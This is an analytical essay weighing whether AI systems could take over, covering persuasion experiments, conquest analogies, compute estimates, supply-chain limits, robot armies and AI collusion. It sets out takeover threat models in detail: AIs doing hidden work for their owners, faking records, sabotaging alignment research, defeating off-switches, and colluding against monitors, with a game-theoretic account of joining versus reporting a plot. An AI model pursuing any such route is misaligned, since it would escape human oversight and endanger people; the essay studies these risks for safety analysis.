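They are also not full threshold sceptics. They exclude military AI from their analysis and say they do not know what will come after the world they describe. Their essay supports the claim that AI will not soon outmatch people who use it well, but they say little about whether it ever will.

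### AI against expert persuaders

Between October 2025 and May 2026, researchers tested half of their prediction, or something close to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered studies with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a human or an AI that tried to change their mind, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Nobody was told whether their partner was human. The AIs were leading models of 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

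The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a second round after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place. The table gives the results in percentage points.

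| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, relative to control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first two studies, no individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

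The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across the groups, this number predicted persuasion very well. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

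In the fourth study, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person relative to the control group, and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence.

These effects had mostly faded by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

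The results seriously weaken the claim that skilled humans are already near the limit of persuasion. They also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that speed is irrelevant to most tasks, because speed seems to have made most of the difference here. But the results do not refute their exact prediction. Changing one's mind about a policy is not acting against one's own interest, and a £1 donation is a smaller version of the test that they had already called uninformative. The experiment also did not include AI-assisted humans. The persuaders worked alone, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text.

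The study leaves Patel's argument mostly unaffected. The AI persuaded strangers without having any authority over them, which is somewhat surprising if trust matters most. But giving a different answer to a survey is very different from obeying an order. As for Ball, the study gives some reason to doubt that human oversight would be much of an obstacle, since an AI might persuade an overseer. A trained overseer who expects to be manipulated, and who would lose their job for giving in, would be harder to persuade than a volunteer in an online study. The finding about speed also means the AI did not need to reason better than the debaters. Proponents can take this as evidence that AI gains influence more easily than they had assumed. Sceptics can reply that a limit on message length would have removed the advantage.

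### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Proponents look to history for evidence about contests over whole countries. In his essay, Kokotajlo argues that a small group can defeat a much larger society without enormous resources or godlike technology. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he had taken the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro invaded the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had.

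Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains part of the conquerors' success, but that they also had better strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have conquered Mexico. The Spaniards judged well which promises they could break and which local groups would join them. They succeeded while also fighting one another, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo concludes that AIs might take over with a moderate advantage, and while competing among themselves.

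Cortés and Pizarro also dealt with the problem of authority that Patel raises, each by taking the emperor hostage and ruling through him. In Mexico this worked until the people of the capital rebelled, and the Spaniards had to fight their way out with heavy losses. Controlling the ruler gave them power quickly, but that power depended on his subjects' continued obedience.

Historians' accounts of the conquest suggest that the small Spanish force had substantial help in defeating the Aztec empire. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's later talk, a participant cited the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to stress that Mexico's peoples were hostile to one another and looked for allies of their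 own. After the conquest, the Spaniards left most native power structures in place and took a very long time to establish direct control.

This objection means that the Spaniards achieved less by themselves, but it does not make the precedent less worrying. An AI coalition would have a much easier task if it could join a human faction in an existing conflict than if it had to defeat humanity alone. The Spaniards ended up in power and later broke their treaties with the allies who had done most of the fighting.

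The other main objection is that disease helped the conquerors. Smallpox spread through Mexico before the final assault, and the Incas were suffering from both a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. After readers pressed this point, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos and disruption. He later withdrew the caveat, saying that three long history books had convinced him he was right the first time, though his note does not give the books' arguments. Afonso is his best case against the objection, because neither plague nor civil war helped him, but it is also the case least like a takeover, since Afonso only wanted ports and had more support from home. If a takeover does require disruption, AIs could still wait for a crisis, but a well-run society in quiet times would be safer than the essay suggests.

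It is also unclear whether intelligence explains the conquerors' success. One reader suggested that they succeeded by doing things their victims could not have imagined, such as inviting an emperor to talks and kidnapping him. Another answered that the Incas understood deception well, and that the Spaniards had more experience of meeting unfamiliar peoples. Kokotajlo himself favours experience as the explanation. No AI will have experience of taking over the world, so the analogy holds only if intelligence can substitute for that experience. Kokotajlo says only that "perhaps" it would, and Ball denies it.

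### Small advantages over many contests

Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes military takeover as a process of convincing people to obey. A conqueror doesn't have to defeat everyone at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. A slight advantage might therefore outweigh the disadvantage of starting small.

The gambler's ruin, a standard result in probability, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are *N* units of power in the world, a coalition of AIs starts with *k* of them, and each contest transfers one unit from the loser to the winner. If the coalition wins each contest with probability *p*, and *r* = (1 − *p*)/*p*, its chance of eventually getting everything is (1 − *r*^*k*)/(1 − *r*^*N*). Suppose it starts with 10 units out of 1,000. If it has a 50% chance of winning each contest, its chance of getting everything is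 1%, the same as its starting share. That rises to about 18% if it has a 50.5% chance of winning each contest, and to about 87% if it has a 55% chance.

The calculation ignores most of the ways people resist. It treats the contests as independent, but people who lose repeatedly to the same opponent usually learn from it or refuse to play. With a 55% chance of winning each contest, the coalition would need roughly 10,000 contests to win everything, so others would have time to notice. They could then combine their 990 units and force a single large contest, in which a small advantage in skill would matter very little. However, a coalition that can raise the stakes as it grows would need far fewer contests.

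AI systems would also have to keep the power they gained. A listener at Kokotajlo's talk asked whether Spanish armour had worked like a ratchet, letting the conquerors hurt others without being hurt. Kokotajlo agreed to some extent, but said that plenty of conquistadors died in battle and that they were nearly wiped out several times. The effects of persuasion seem to fade, since most of the AI's effect in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues had gone within months, though they leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain it. Money, legal ownership and control of computer systems would probably last longer than a change of opinion.

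History suggests that power eventually stops compounding. A participant in the same discussion asked why, if each conquest makes the next one easier, no empire had ever covered the whole world. Others answered that communication and loyalty become harder to maintain as an empire grows. By one participant's rough estimate, large premodern empires tended to stop growing at around 60 million people. The Mongols reached about 110 million and then split within a generation. These limits come from the difficulty of holding a large group of people together, and it is an open question whether AIs would find that easier.

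### What each side has to show

The disagreement is about how much a side's chance of winning rises with its intelligence when the other side is trying to stop it. Examples without an opponent, such as Ball's superintelligence trying to predict where the rivers will run or an AI discovering a new drug, provide little evidence about this.

Sceptics have to show that the returns to intelligence level off before AIs can win, on every workable route to power. Their argument has to cover AIs that may already have jobs, money and people's trust, not just a lone AI that starts with nothing. Their best evidence would be cases in which a much more capable attacker kept losing to a weaker defender, for reasons that greater ability would not overcome. Faster feedback and legitimate authority are promising explanations for such losses, since a defender can have either without being clever. Sceptics would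 still have to explain why AIs could not acquire the same advantages.

Proponents have to show that AI keeps its advantage against people who know they are in a contest and have something to lose, that its gains last long enough to help with the next contest, and that the losers do not unite in time. The persuasion studies do not directly support any of this. In a better test, overseers would guard access to a system for several months and be paid well for refusing every request, while AIs and AI-assisted humans tried to talk them into granting it. If the AIs did clearly better, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be wrong. If they did no better, proponents would need to rely less on persuasion and more on what AIs could do with money, machines and computer access.

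## Whether AIs could obtain the labour and physical means

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs might be able to take over without being smarter than humans if there were enough of them. For the sake of argument, he supposes that people keep building AIs that coordinate with each other to try to overthrow humanity, and that these AIs have only human-like skill at research and planning. He then imagines highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as people on Earth and multiplying quickly, who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks a large population of AIs without bodies should worry people for the same reason those humans would.

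### Counting the copies

Training an AI model takes a vast amount of computation, but developers do it only once, and each copy is then fairly cheap to run. Karnofsky works out how many copies a developer could run with the computing power that it took to train the first human-level AI. He measures computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and takes his figures from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, adjusted to suit an AI that arrives in about 2036. He assumes that:

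- Training takes 10^30 FLOP. This is about ten times Cotra's central estimate of what will be available in 2036, and near the 30th percentile of what one of her methods says training will need.
- Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second, a tenth of her central estimate.
- Each copy can do anything that a human working remotely from a computer could do.
- The developer can use as much computation for running copies as it used for training.

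Dividing 10^30 by 10^14 gives 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years, so the developer could run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow as the copies earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently.

The 300 million figure is an amount of work, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If training took three months, the same machines could run about 1.3 billion copies at a time.

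The training hardware may not be available to run all these copies, though. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that a company needs that hardware to train its next model. Its very rough guess is that an AI company would use 60% of its computing for customers, 30% for training and 10% for experiments, and every copy the company ran as a researcher would leave less for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, guesses that a company that had automated its own research might use a fifth of its computing to run its AI workers. A fifth of Karnofsky's total would still be 60 million copies, so this objection does not matter much.

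The weakest step is the estimate of how much computing power one AI worker needs, because in 2022 no AI could do a remote worker's job, so nobody could measure it. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published by the AI research group Epoch AI in October 2025, allows a partial check. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware could produce about 19 trillion tokens (short chunks of text) a day with GPT-5. A human thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5 would equal 80 million people if its tokens were as useful as human thoughts, which they probably aren't. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers instead. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI settled on 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

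OpenAI had about 10^25 FLOP a day for running models. At Karnofsky's 10^14 FLOP per second for each worker, that would support about 1.2 million workers, fewer than Epoch AI's median. His assumption about computation therefore looks cautious, if anything, but only for tasks that GPT-5 could already do. The first AIs to match top human experts may do it by thinking for a very long time about each problem. If a day of expert work took 100 times as much computation as he assumed, his 300 million workers would become 3 million. The number might soon rise again, because one of the reports in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, it would fall 100-fold in under two years.

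Other estimates vary widely, partly because they count different things. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will be able to run a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. *Counting AGIs*, which collects such estimates, quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's guess of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

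| Source | Hardware | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | What it took to train the first human-level AI, about 2036 | 300 million for a year |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's, for running models | 7 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Memory for AI chips shipped through 2027 | 33–171 million frontier agents at once, or billions using efficient open models |
| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's, end of 2027 | 1 million, at 50 times human speed |
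| *Counting AGIs*, quoting Aschenbrenner | The AI chips in use when human-level AI arrives | Perhaps 100 million |

These are all estimates of what the hardware could support. For September 2026, Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform, one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. An agent is also not equivalent to a human worker, since it may do far more than a person at some tasks and fail at others. Karnofsky was describing a later and more capable AI, so the count does not refute him, but it suggests that nobody is yet close to running the population he had in mind.

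All those copies would also be working for somebody, so to help with a takeover they would have to do work their employer did not know about. Greenblatt thinks this could become easy once AIs write most of a company's code, because the staff could no longer check what the machines were running. The share of copies doing hidden work would not have to be large. One percent of Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers would be 70,000, several times the combined staff of all the leading AI companies.

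### A base that people cannot switch off

If people realised what was happening, they could attack or shut down the few places where most servers are. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers, do research and build equipment. They might give human allies valuable inventions and ask them to buy land and rent servers, so that people owned the headquarters on paper. Or they might stay on a company's machines and fake the records so that they seemed to be working for it. A headquarters could grow until it had enough weapons and human allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

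Keeping AIs few in number might not prevent a takeover. If people restricted human-level AI to a small part of the world's computers, a single escaped AI could still spread to the rest, which the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". It could break into some servers, make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people and rent more machines. To outsiders, this might look like a few traders renting servers for a hedge fund.

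How easily AIs could secretly obtain the computers they need depends on which machines can run them. If a model capable of takeover needed thousands of the best chips, the chips' owners would probably notice they were missing, and the electricity company might notice the power use. If an ordinary office server were enough, nobody could monitor every machine that might be running the model. Running a model undetected gets easier as AI becomes cheaper, though the newest and most capable models will usually be the hardest to hide.

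### The supply-chain objection

Even a secret headquarters needs electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people currently provide nearly all of them. Chips are even harder to replace. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* explains that a frontier AI chip needs an advanced processor, stacks of very fast memory and special packaging to join them. In 2025, just four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging by value. If AIs killed most people, or merely caused enough chaos to stop trade, power grids might fail within days or weeks and nobody would be making new parts, so the AIs would not survive either.

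Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that people are as fundamental to an AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to people, so a superintelligence would try to keep humanity going. Swoboda and colleagues discuss this argument in their paper on popular arguments against AI risk.

In one of Greenblatt's scenarios, an escaped AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons. He thinks this is technically feasible for AIs that are merely fast, human-level and very well coordinated. But he asks whether the attack would also ruin the AI, since it would need its own industrial base, run by loyal humans, enslaved humans or robots. He has not worked out how quickly the AI could get enough robots, how many of them people would destroy once they suspected an AI, or how much force it would take to deal with the survivors.

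Some proponents reply that an AI could start again from very little. They imagine that everyone is dead and one brilliant AI remains, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses, each set runs another copy of the AI, and the copies build more robots from scrap. In time they make new chips, using machines that are much slower and simpler than today's because the chips don't have to compete on price. This does seem possible if the robots are dexterous enough, but it depends heavily on everyone being dead, because survivors would have strong reasons to smash the solar panels and could do so easily.

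Takeover requires lasting power but not extinction, so evidence about extinction can be misleading about takeover. Killing everyone may be extremely hard because people live in so many remote places. A finding that AI could not do it would be evidence against the scenario with biological weapons, but AIs might still be able to rule people who were still alive.

### Keeping people at work

AIs that want to survive could take over the economy while it is still running instead of wrecking it, just as people who seize power in a coup use the existing power stations rather than building their own. Karnofsky's AIs could get human help through deception and threats, but also by honestly telling people that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better. Most workers would not have to know they were helping, because an engineer who keeps a gas turbine running gets paid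 in the same way whoever owns the data centre it powers.

This is a good answer because it accepts that AIs would have to preserve the human economy. Being useful is not enough to keep people in charge, as Richards's own comparison suggests, since people depend on plants without being controlled by them.

AIs that relied on human workers would not have decisive or lasting power if those workers could end AI rule by staying at home for a month. The AIs would have to prevent a general strike or be able to outlast one. They might pay workers well, make each group afraid of what the others would do, or stockpile parts and fuel. Eventually they would probably also need force, which would require obedient soldiers and police officers until machines could do their work. The argument that AIs could rely on human workers is therefore strongest for AIs that already have a government or an army on their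 side.

### Waiting for robots

AIs could avoid depending on workers by waiting until robots had replaced them. Greenblatt calls this the "humans give the AIs everything they need" story and thinks it may be the most plausible one. In it, the AIs behave well, cure diseases and help industry grow, while quietly sabotaging the research that would show they are misaligned. People are delighted and put them in charge of more and more. The AIs act only when people start to get in their way, by which time there may be vast numbers of robots and armies run entirely by AI. They might never have to act openly.

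AIs could have to wait a long time for enough capable robots. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, reports that humanoid robots cost about $100,000 each, that companies make perhaps 10,000 a year, and that the robots barely have the dexterity of a toddler. He expects costs to fall steeply with scale. The cost of solar energy fell 20% with each doubling of production. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the cost of a robot to about $11,000 and raise output to 10 million a year, which would take ten years if output doubled every year.

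Superintelligence might speed up robot production enormously. A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs, how quickly could they become a significant part of the work force?* guesses that factories would be making a billion humanoid robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. Starting from 10,000 a year, that takes nearly 17 doublings, or one every three weeks. The commenter argues that bottlenecks cannot be as severe as people think, because SpaceX seems to have moved about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin. But a fivefold difference between two rocket companies is weak evidence that robot production could rise 100,000-fold in a year. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) takes an approach that is easier to check, based on how quickly other industries have grown, how long factories take to build and where the components would come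 from. It points out that robots are physical objects and, unlike software, cannot simply be copied.

A new technology might also make most of the supply chain unnecessary. Greenblatt considers it pretty plausible that very superhuman AIs could develop something like nanotechnology, tiny machines that build things out of molecules, and so gain military power very quickly. The AIs would then have little need to wait. Nobody knows how long the research would take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that almost nobody is trying to estimate the time and resources that advanced AI would need to develop particular technologies.

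Greenblatt lists several reasons why the AIs might strike early rather than wait: a newer model with different goals could replace them, people could become alarmed and respond, or the AIs could be impatient. He hopes that people can reduce the risk of takeover over time, so that misaligned AIs have to act before they are ready and get caught. The supply-chain objection supports this hope, because it implies that an early attempt would be much more likely to fail.

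### The robot army

In Greenblatt's "sudden robot coup" scenario, AIs could take over without the whole economy being automated. The United States and China each build a huge army of autonomous robots to compete with the other, and the robots on both sides then act together to seize power. They might use cyberattacks to confuse the human response, and so might win while people still thought human forces were stronger. They would not have to kill many people, because resistance would be pointless.

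People would presumably fit such an army with off-switches, but Greenblatt explains that good ones are hard to build. The robots must not be able to tamper with the switch, even though very clever AIs may be controlling them and may have helped design it. The switch must also work from a distance, so the robots must be unable to block the signal. Accepting a remote command gives an enemy something to hack, so robots that are secure against hacking tend to ignore outside commands. Generals would worry about the enemy finding their shutdown code, and might well prefer switches that are hard to use.

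The robots would still need ammunition, fuel and repairs after the coup, so the AIs would still depend on human workers. But the army would let the AIs force those workers to keep working, which they could not do before. This seems a much stronger answer to the supply-chain objection than scavenging robots are. Greenblatt adds that the plan does not require very superhuman abilities, because people would have built the army and handed it to the AIs.

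The scenario requires governments to be quite foolish. They would have to build forces large enough to defeat everyone else and give AI direct control of them before they had good reason to trust it. But fear of a rival has often led governments to accept risks they would otherwise have refused. The two armies would also have to act together, or one would have to be able to defeat the other. Whether AIs from rival countries would cooperate is a separate question.

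### Five checkpoints

Sceptics sometimes combine these points into a more general argument that a superintelligence would have to get past several obstacles before it could threaten humanity, and that people could stop it at any of them. Steven Pinker's version is that nobody should build a malevolent, all-powerful computer. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument with five checkpoints: whether people build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, fully automate the economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and can shut it down. They conclude that the argument fails, but their replies vary in quality.

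On resources, they answer that a superintelligence could make money in financial markets, influence public opinion and break into computer systems, and so would probably not need human assistance. But money is only useful if somebody will sell the AI electricity and chips, so these examples show that people might help it without realising, not that it wouldn't need their help. Unfortunately, they give no separate answer about the automated economy, which may be the best checkpoint of all. Replacing the world's workers with robots would take years and be impossible to hide. But it would also be very profitable, so people might continue even if they noticed what was happening.

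Swoboda and colleagues are right that a superintelligence would not need permission to use weapons if it could hack the systems that control them. How much this helps depends on the weapon. Hacking could turn a fleet of autonomous drones against its owners, but hacking alone could not load a missile that soldiers have to load by hand.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the AI might have hidden copies in many places, or that power grids and banks might depend on it so much that switching it off would do great damage. Whether it could hide copies depends, again, on what hardware it needs. The argument about damage is more convincing, and it applies even if the AI isn't clever, since a government might hesitate to switch off any system that kept its hospitals running.

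They think the most promising checkpoint is the decision whether to build a superintelligence, though they doubt that people would use that checkpoint well. Developers may fail to recognise a dangerous model, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and the methods for looking inside models can mislead. Competing companies may also not agree to stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to pause for six months, and none of the leading ones did. This is decent evidence of how companies respond to an open letter, but it is less useful for predicting how they would respond to a disaster.

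How much the five checkpoints help also depends on whether people would fail at them for the same reason. If people had an independent 50% chance of stopping an AI at each one, they would stop it 97% of the time. But if a single mistake, such as believing that the AI was on their side, would make them miss every chance, five checkpoints would be no better than one. This is why Greenblatt's story about AIs that patiently behave well is worrying.

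### What a takeover benchmark leaves out

TakeOverBench, a website that tracks progress towards AI takeover, gathers benchmark results for eight dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. The list comes from the 2023 paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Self-proliferation, an AI's ability to spread copies of itself, is the most relevant to whether AIs could find somewhere to run that people cannot switch off.

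The site links these capabilities to four scenarios, in which AI takes over with weapons of mass destruction, by persuasion, by improving itself, or through collusion among AIs in powerful positions. According to the site, some benchmark scores may not reflect the real danger, and experts may disagree about the scenarios.

None of the eight capabilities that TakeOverBench tracks concerns robots, factories, electricity or repairs, and the site does not track defences either. These omissions matter most for the scenario in which AIs in powerful positions collude. TakeOverBench lists planning, situational awareness and political strategy for this scenario, but it also requires people to have put AIs in those positions, which no test of a model can measure. For the self-improvement scenario, the site lists only AI development, although the AI would still need physical resources. Takeover would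 be far easier in a world where AIs commanded the armed forces than in one where they answered customers' emails, even if the scores on all eight capabilities were identical.

### How much automation takeover would require

AIs do not appear to need a fully automated economy to take over. If robots ran every factory but people still commanded the armed forces, people could bomb the data centres, though the consequences for them might be terrible. If robots instead made up most of the armed forces, the AIs could force the people who still ran the factories to keep working. So handing over the military probably does more to make a takeover possible than handing over industry does, even though industry accounts for far more of the work.

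AIs of roughly human ability might be able to take over if the military were largely automated, provided that they could plan over months, hide their plans and disable the off-switches. With the economy and armed forces of 2026, AIs would need either armed human followers or a technology that nobody has yet built, and getting either would take much more ability than a good human professional has. Having many copies would help in both cases, mostly with planning, hacking and research, but the copies would not replace a power station's engineers. Those engineers would remain an obstacle until the AIs could coerce them, keep them content or do without them.

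## Whether AI systems would act as one group

A million copies of an AI are a large force only if they are on the same side. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that they would be, and people who discuss what AIs could do "together" often assume it without noticing. To act together, AIs need to be able to communicate and make reliable bargains. They also need a motive, which may be a shared goal or what each AI expects to gain from a deal.

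The fact that AI systems would succeed in a takeover if they all acted together does not show that they are capable of one. They would also need a way to agree on a plan and a reason to take part. Similarly, the drivers in a city would bring it to a standstill for hours if they all stopped across the nearest junction at noon, but it would be odd to say they have the power to shut the city down, because they have no way to agree on the plan and hardly any of them would want to. Ability and motive call for different remedies. People can reduce AIs' ability to coordinate by cutting communications, but to remove the motive they have to change what the AIs want or what they can expect to gain.

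How much ability AIs need to act as one group also depends on their motives. AIs that want exactly the same thing don't need an enforceable bargain, because none of them has a reason to cheat. AIs with rival goals need some guarantee that the strongest of them won't keep everything after they win.

### Reasons to combine

Copies of a single model are the most obvious candidates for a coalition. They share weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds, so they tend to share dispositions. A copy can estimate whether another copy would keep a secret by considering what it would do in the same position.

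Copies of a model share weights but may not share goals. If each copy wants to keep *itself* running, each has a different goal, and they may compete for the same hardware. Their instructions can also set them against each other. A company might have one copy write code and another search that code for sabotage and report whatever it finds. Whether the reviewer follows its orders or sides with the other copy depends on how training has shaped the model, and nobody can settle that by reasoning alone.

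A few developers supply most of the leading models, so a coalition might need to include only a few kinds of AI. Karnofsky thinks it reasonably likely that AIs built by very similar processes would share many goals, or find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans. But similarity can also cause conflict, as when two people want the same job.

AIs with different goals might still strike a deal. Suppose two AIs each want control of the world's resources, and people will switch both off unless the AIs act. Each AI values getting everything at 1 and getting nothing at 0. If they have a 60% chance of defeating humanity together, and would then toss a coin for the winnings, the attempt is worth 0.3 to each, compared with 0 for being switched off. The deal would be pointless only if each AI minded the other's victory as much as it valued its own, which is true of very few pairs of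 goals. In that case, a coin toss between winning (1) and seeing the other win (−1) would be worth 0 on average, the same as being switched off.

This shows that AIs would usually have something to gain from each other, but a deal with people might still be better. If people credibly promised one of these AIs 40% of the resources for its help against the other, and it valued that share at 0.4, it should accept. Proponents can reply that people could not rely on such an AI because they cannot tell whether it intends to keep its word, whereas very intelligent AIs might predict each other well enough to know. But an AI that predicted wrongly could be left with nothing. The AIs might avoid this risk by jointly building a new AI that pursues a compromise between their goals, but each would then have to verify that the other had not tampered with it.

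### Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile

Many proposals for controlling powerful AI use some AIs to check others, and a common objection is that the AIs would all collude. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that nobody had properly defended this assumption and that people had dismissed a promising approach because of it. He adapted the argument from his technical report *Reframing Superintelligence*, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* later restated it.

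Drexler wants to get trustworthy answers from AIs that nobody trusts. Suppose a government wants a plan for securing its power grid. It could ask several AIs, trained by different teams on different data, to propose competing plans, and then reward other AIs for finding flaws. None of the AIs can message the others or remember earlier rounds, and each knows only what it needs for its own task. A plan with a deliberate weakness survives only if no critic that notices it reports it.

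Drexler argues that collusion gets harder when it needs many participants and one defector can ruin it. It also gets harder when the participants have different histories and objectives, can communicate only through narrow channels, and each make a single decision without watching how the others behave over time. He adds that engineers have reasons to build systems this way even if they aren't worried about collusion. For example, diverse proposals and independent critics produce better answers.

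Some proponents reply that AIs much smarter than people would see that they could all do better by cooperating. Each could estimate how likely the others were to cooperate, and join in if the estimate was high enough, without exchanging messages. This is plausible for two AIs of the same kind but less convincing for a large, mixed group, because an AI would have to predict the behaviour of minds quite unlike its own, and some of them might have been trained to expose it.

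Having more AIs doesn't always make collusion harder, however. Dictators often keep their inner circle small because a larger one makes it easier for a rebel to find enough allies for a coup. Similarly, if a takeover needs only some of the AIs, having more of them makes it easier to find enough participants. The protection Drexler describes requires both a large number of AIs and the ability of any one defector to stop the plan.

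Drexler's argument is also narrower than threshold sceptics need. He claims that people can arrange AIs in ways that resist collusion, so describing one arrangement that fails doesn't refute him. But for this to keep AIs below the threshold, people would have to arrange most of the world's powerful AIs that way and keep doing so. Companies have a reason not to, because they want agents that work for days, remember what they have done and pass messages to one another. Drexler's approach is a good way to get advice from AIs that people don't trust, but it gives much less protection against AIs that are already running a business or an army.

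### Joining or reporting

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* asks which conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested superintelligent AI. Suppose, for example, that an AI is invited to join a takeover attempt. If it joins and the attempt succeeds, it gains *W*. If it joins and the attempt fails, it loses *L*, perhaps because people delete or retrain it. If it reports the plan, the attempt ends and people give it a reward *R*, such as more computing power for a project it cares about. All three are measured relative to its present situation.

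If joining succeeds with probability *p*, its expected value is *pW* − (1 − *p*)*L*. The AI prefers joining to reporting if this value is greater than *R*, which is true when *p* > (*R* + *L*)/(*W* + *L*).

| Situation | Gain from success | Loss from failure | Reward for reporting | Joins if chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 50 | 10 | 40% |
| Larger reward | 100 | 50 | 40 | 60% |
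| Larger penalty | 100 | 200 | 10 | 70% |
| Smaller share of the winnings | 50 | 50 | 10 | 60% |
| Nothing left to lose | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10% |

The last row is the most worrying, because a company that already plans to delete a model next month has little left to threaten it with. Promising to preserve old models, or to let them keep pursuing some of their aims, would give them something to lose.

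The chance of success depends in turn on what the other AIs do. Suppose the attempt needs ten AIs and has an 80% chance of success if nobody reports it. If each of the other nine has an independent 5% chance of reporting, the overall chance falls to about 50%, and the AI in the starting case still joins. If each has a 10% chance, it falls to 31%, and the AI reports. The AI switches from joining to reporting when each of the others has about a 7% chance of reporting. If the attempt needs a hundred AIs, the switch happens at about 0.7%, so an AI would have reason to worry even if each of the others were very unlikely to report.

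AI systems' expectations about each other can be self-fulfilling. If every AI expects the others to keep a takeover plot secret, they all join, but if they expect a few to inform on it, each has a reason to inform first. Competition authorities exploit this when they offer leniency to the first cartel member to confess.

If ten identical copies of an AI receive the same invitation in the same circumstances, they will probably all make the same choice. A copy that takes this into account can treat its own decision to join as strong evidence that the others will join too, so its chance of success is back near 80%. Adding more copies doesn't add independent chances that one of them will inform on the group.

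Rewards also work only if the AI believes it will receive them. People who learn that conspirators approached a model might retrain it as a precaution, which would penalize it for reporting. Generous rewards would also give AIs a reason to invent conspiracies, so people would need a way to check each report. An AI that cares about honesty might report without any reward, but then people's safety would depend on its values rather than on the incentives.

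### Tools that work for both sides

Karnofsky suggests in a footnote that AIs could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other. A reader asked what would stop a person from posing as an AI to ask about the plans, or stop the overseers from reading the mailboxes. The reader objected more broadly that whatever helps AIs trust each other should also help people check them. For example, if an AI could examine another AI's weights and confirm that it would keep a promise, the company that owns those weights could presumably do the same. The company would have an advantage, because it has full access to its own models and a rival company's AI normally has no such access.

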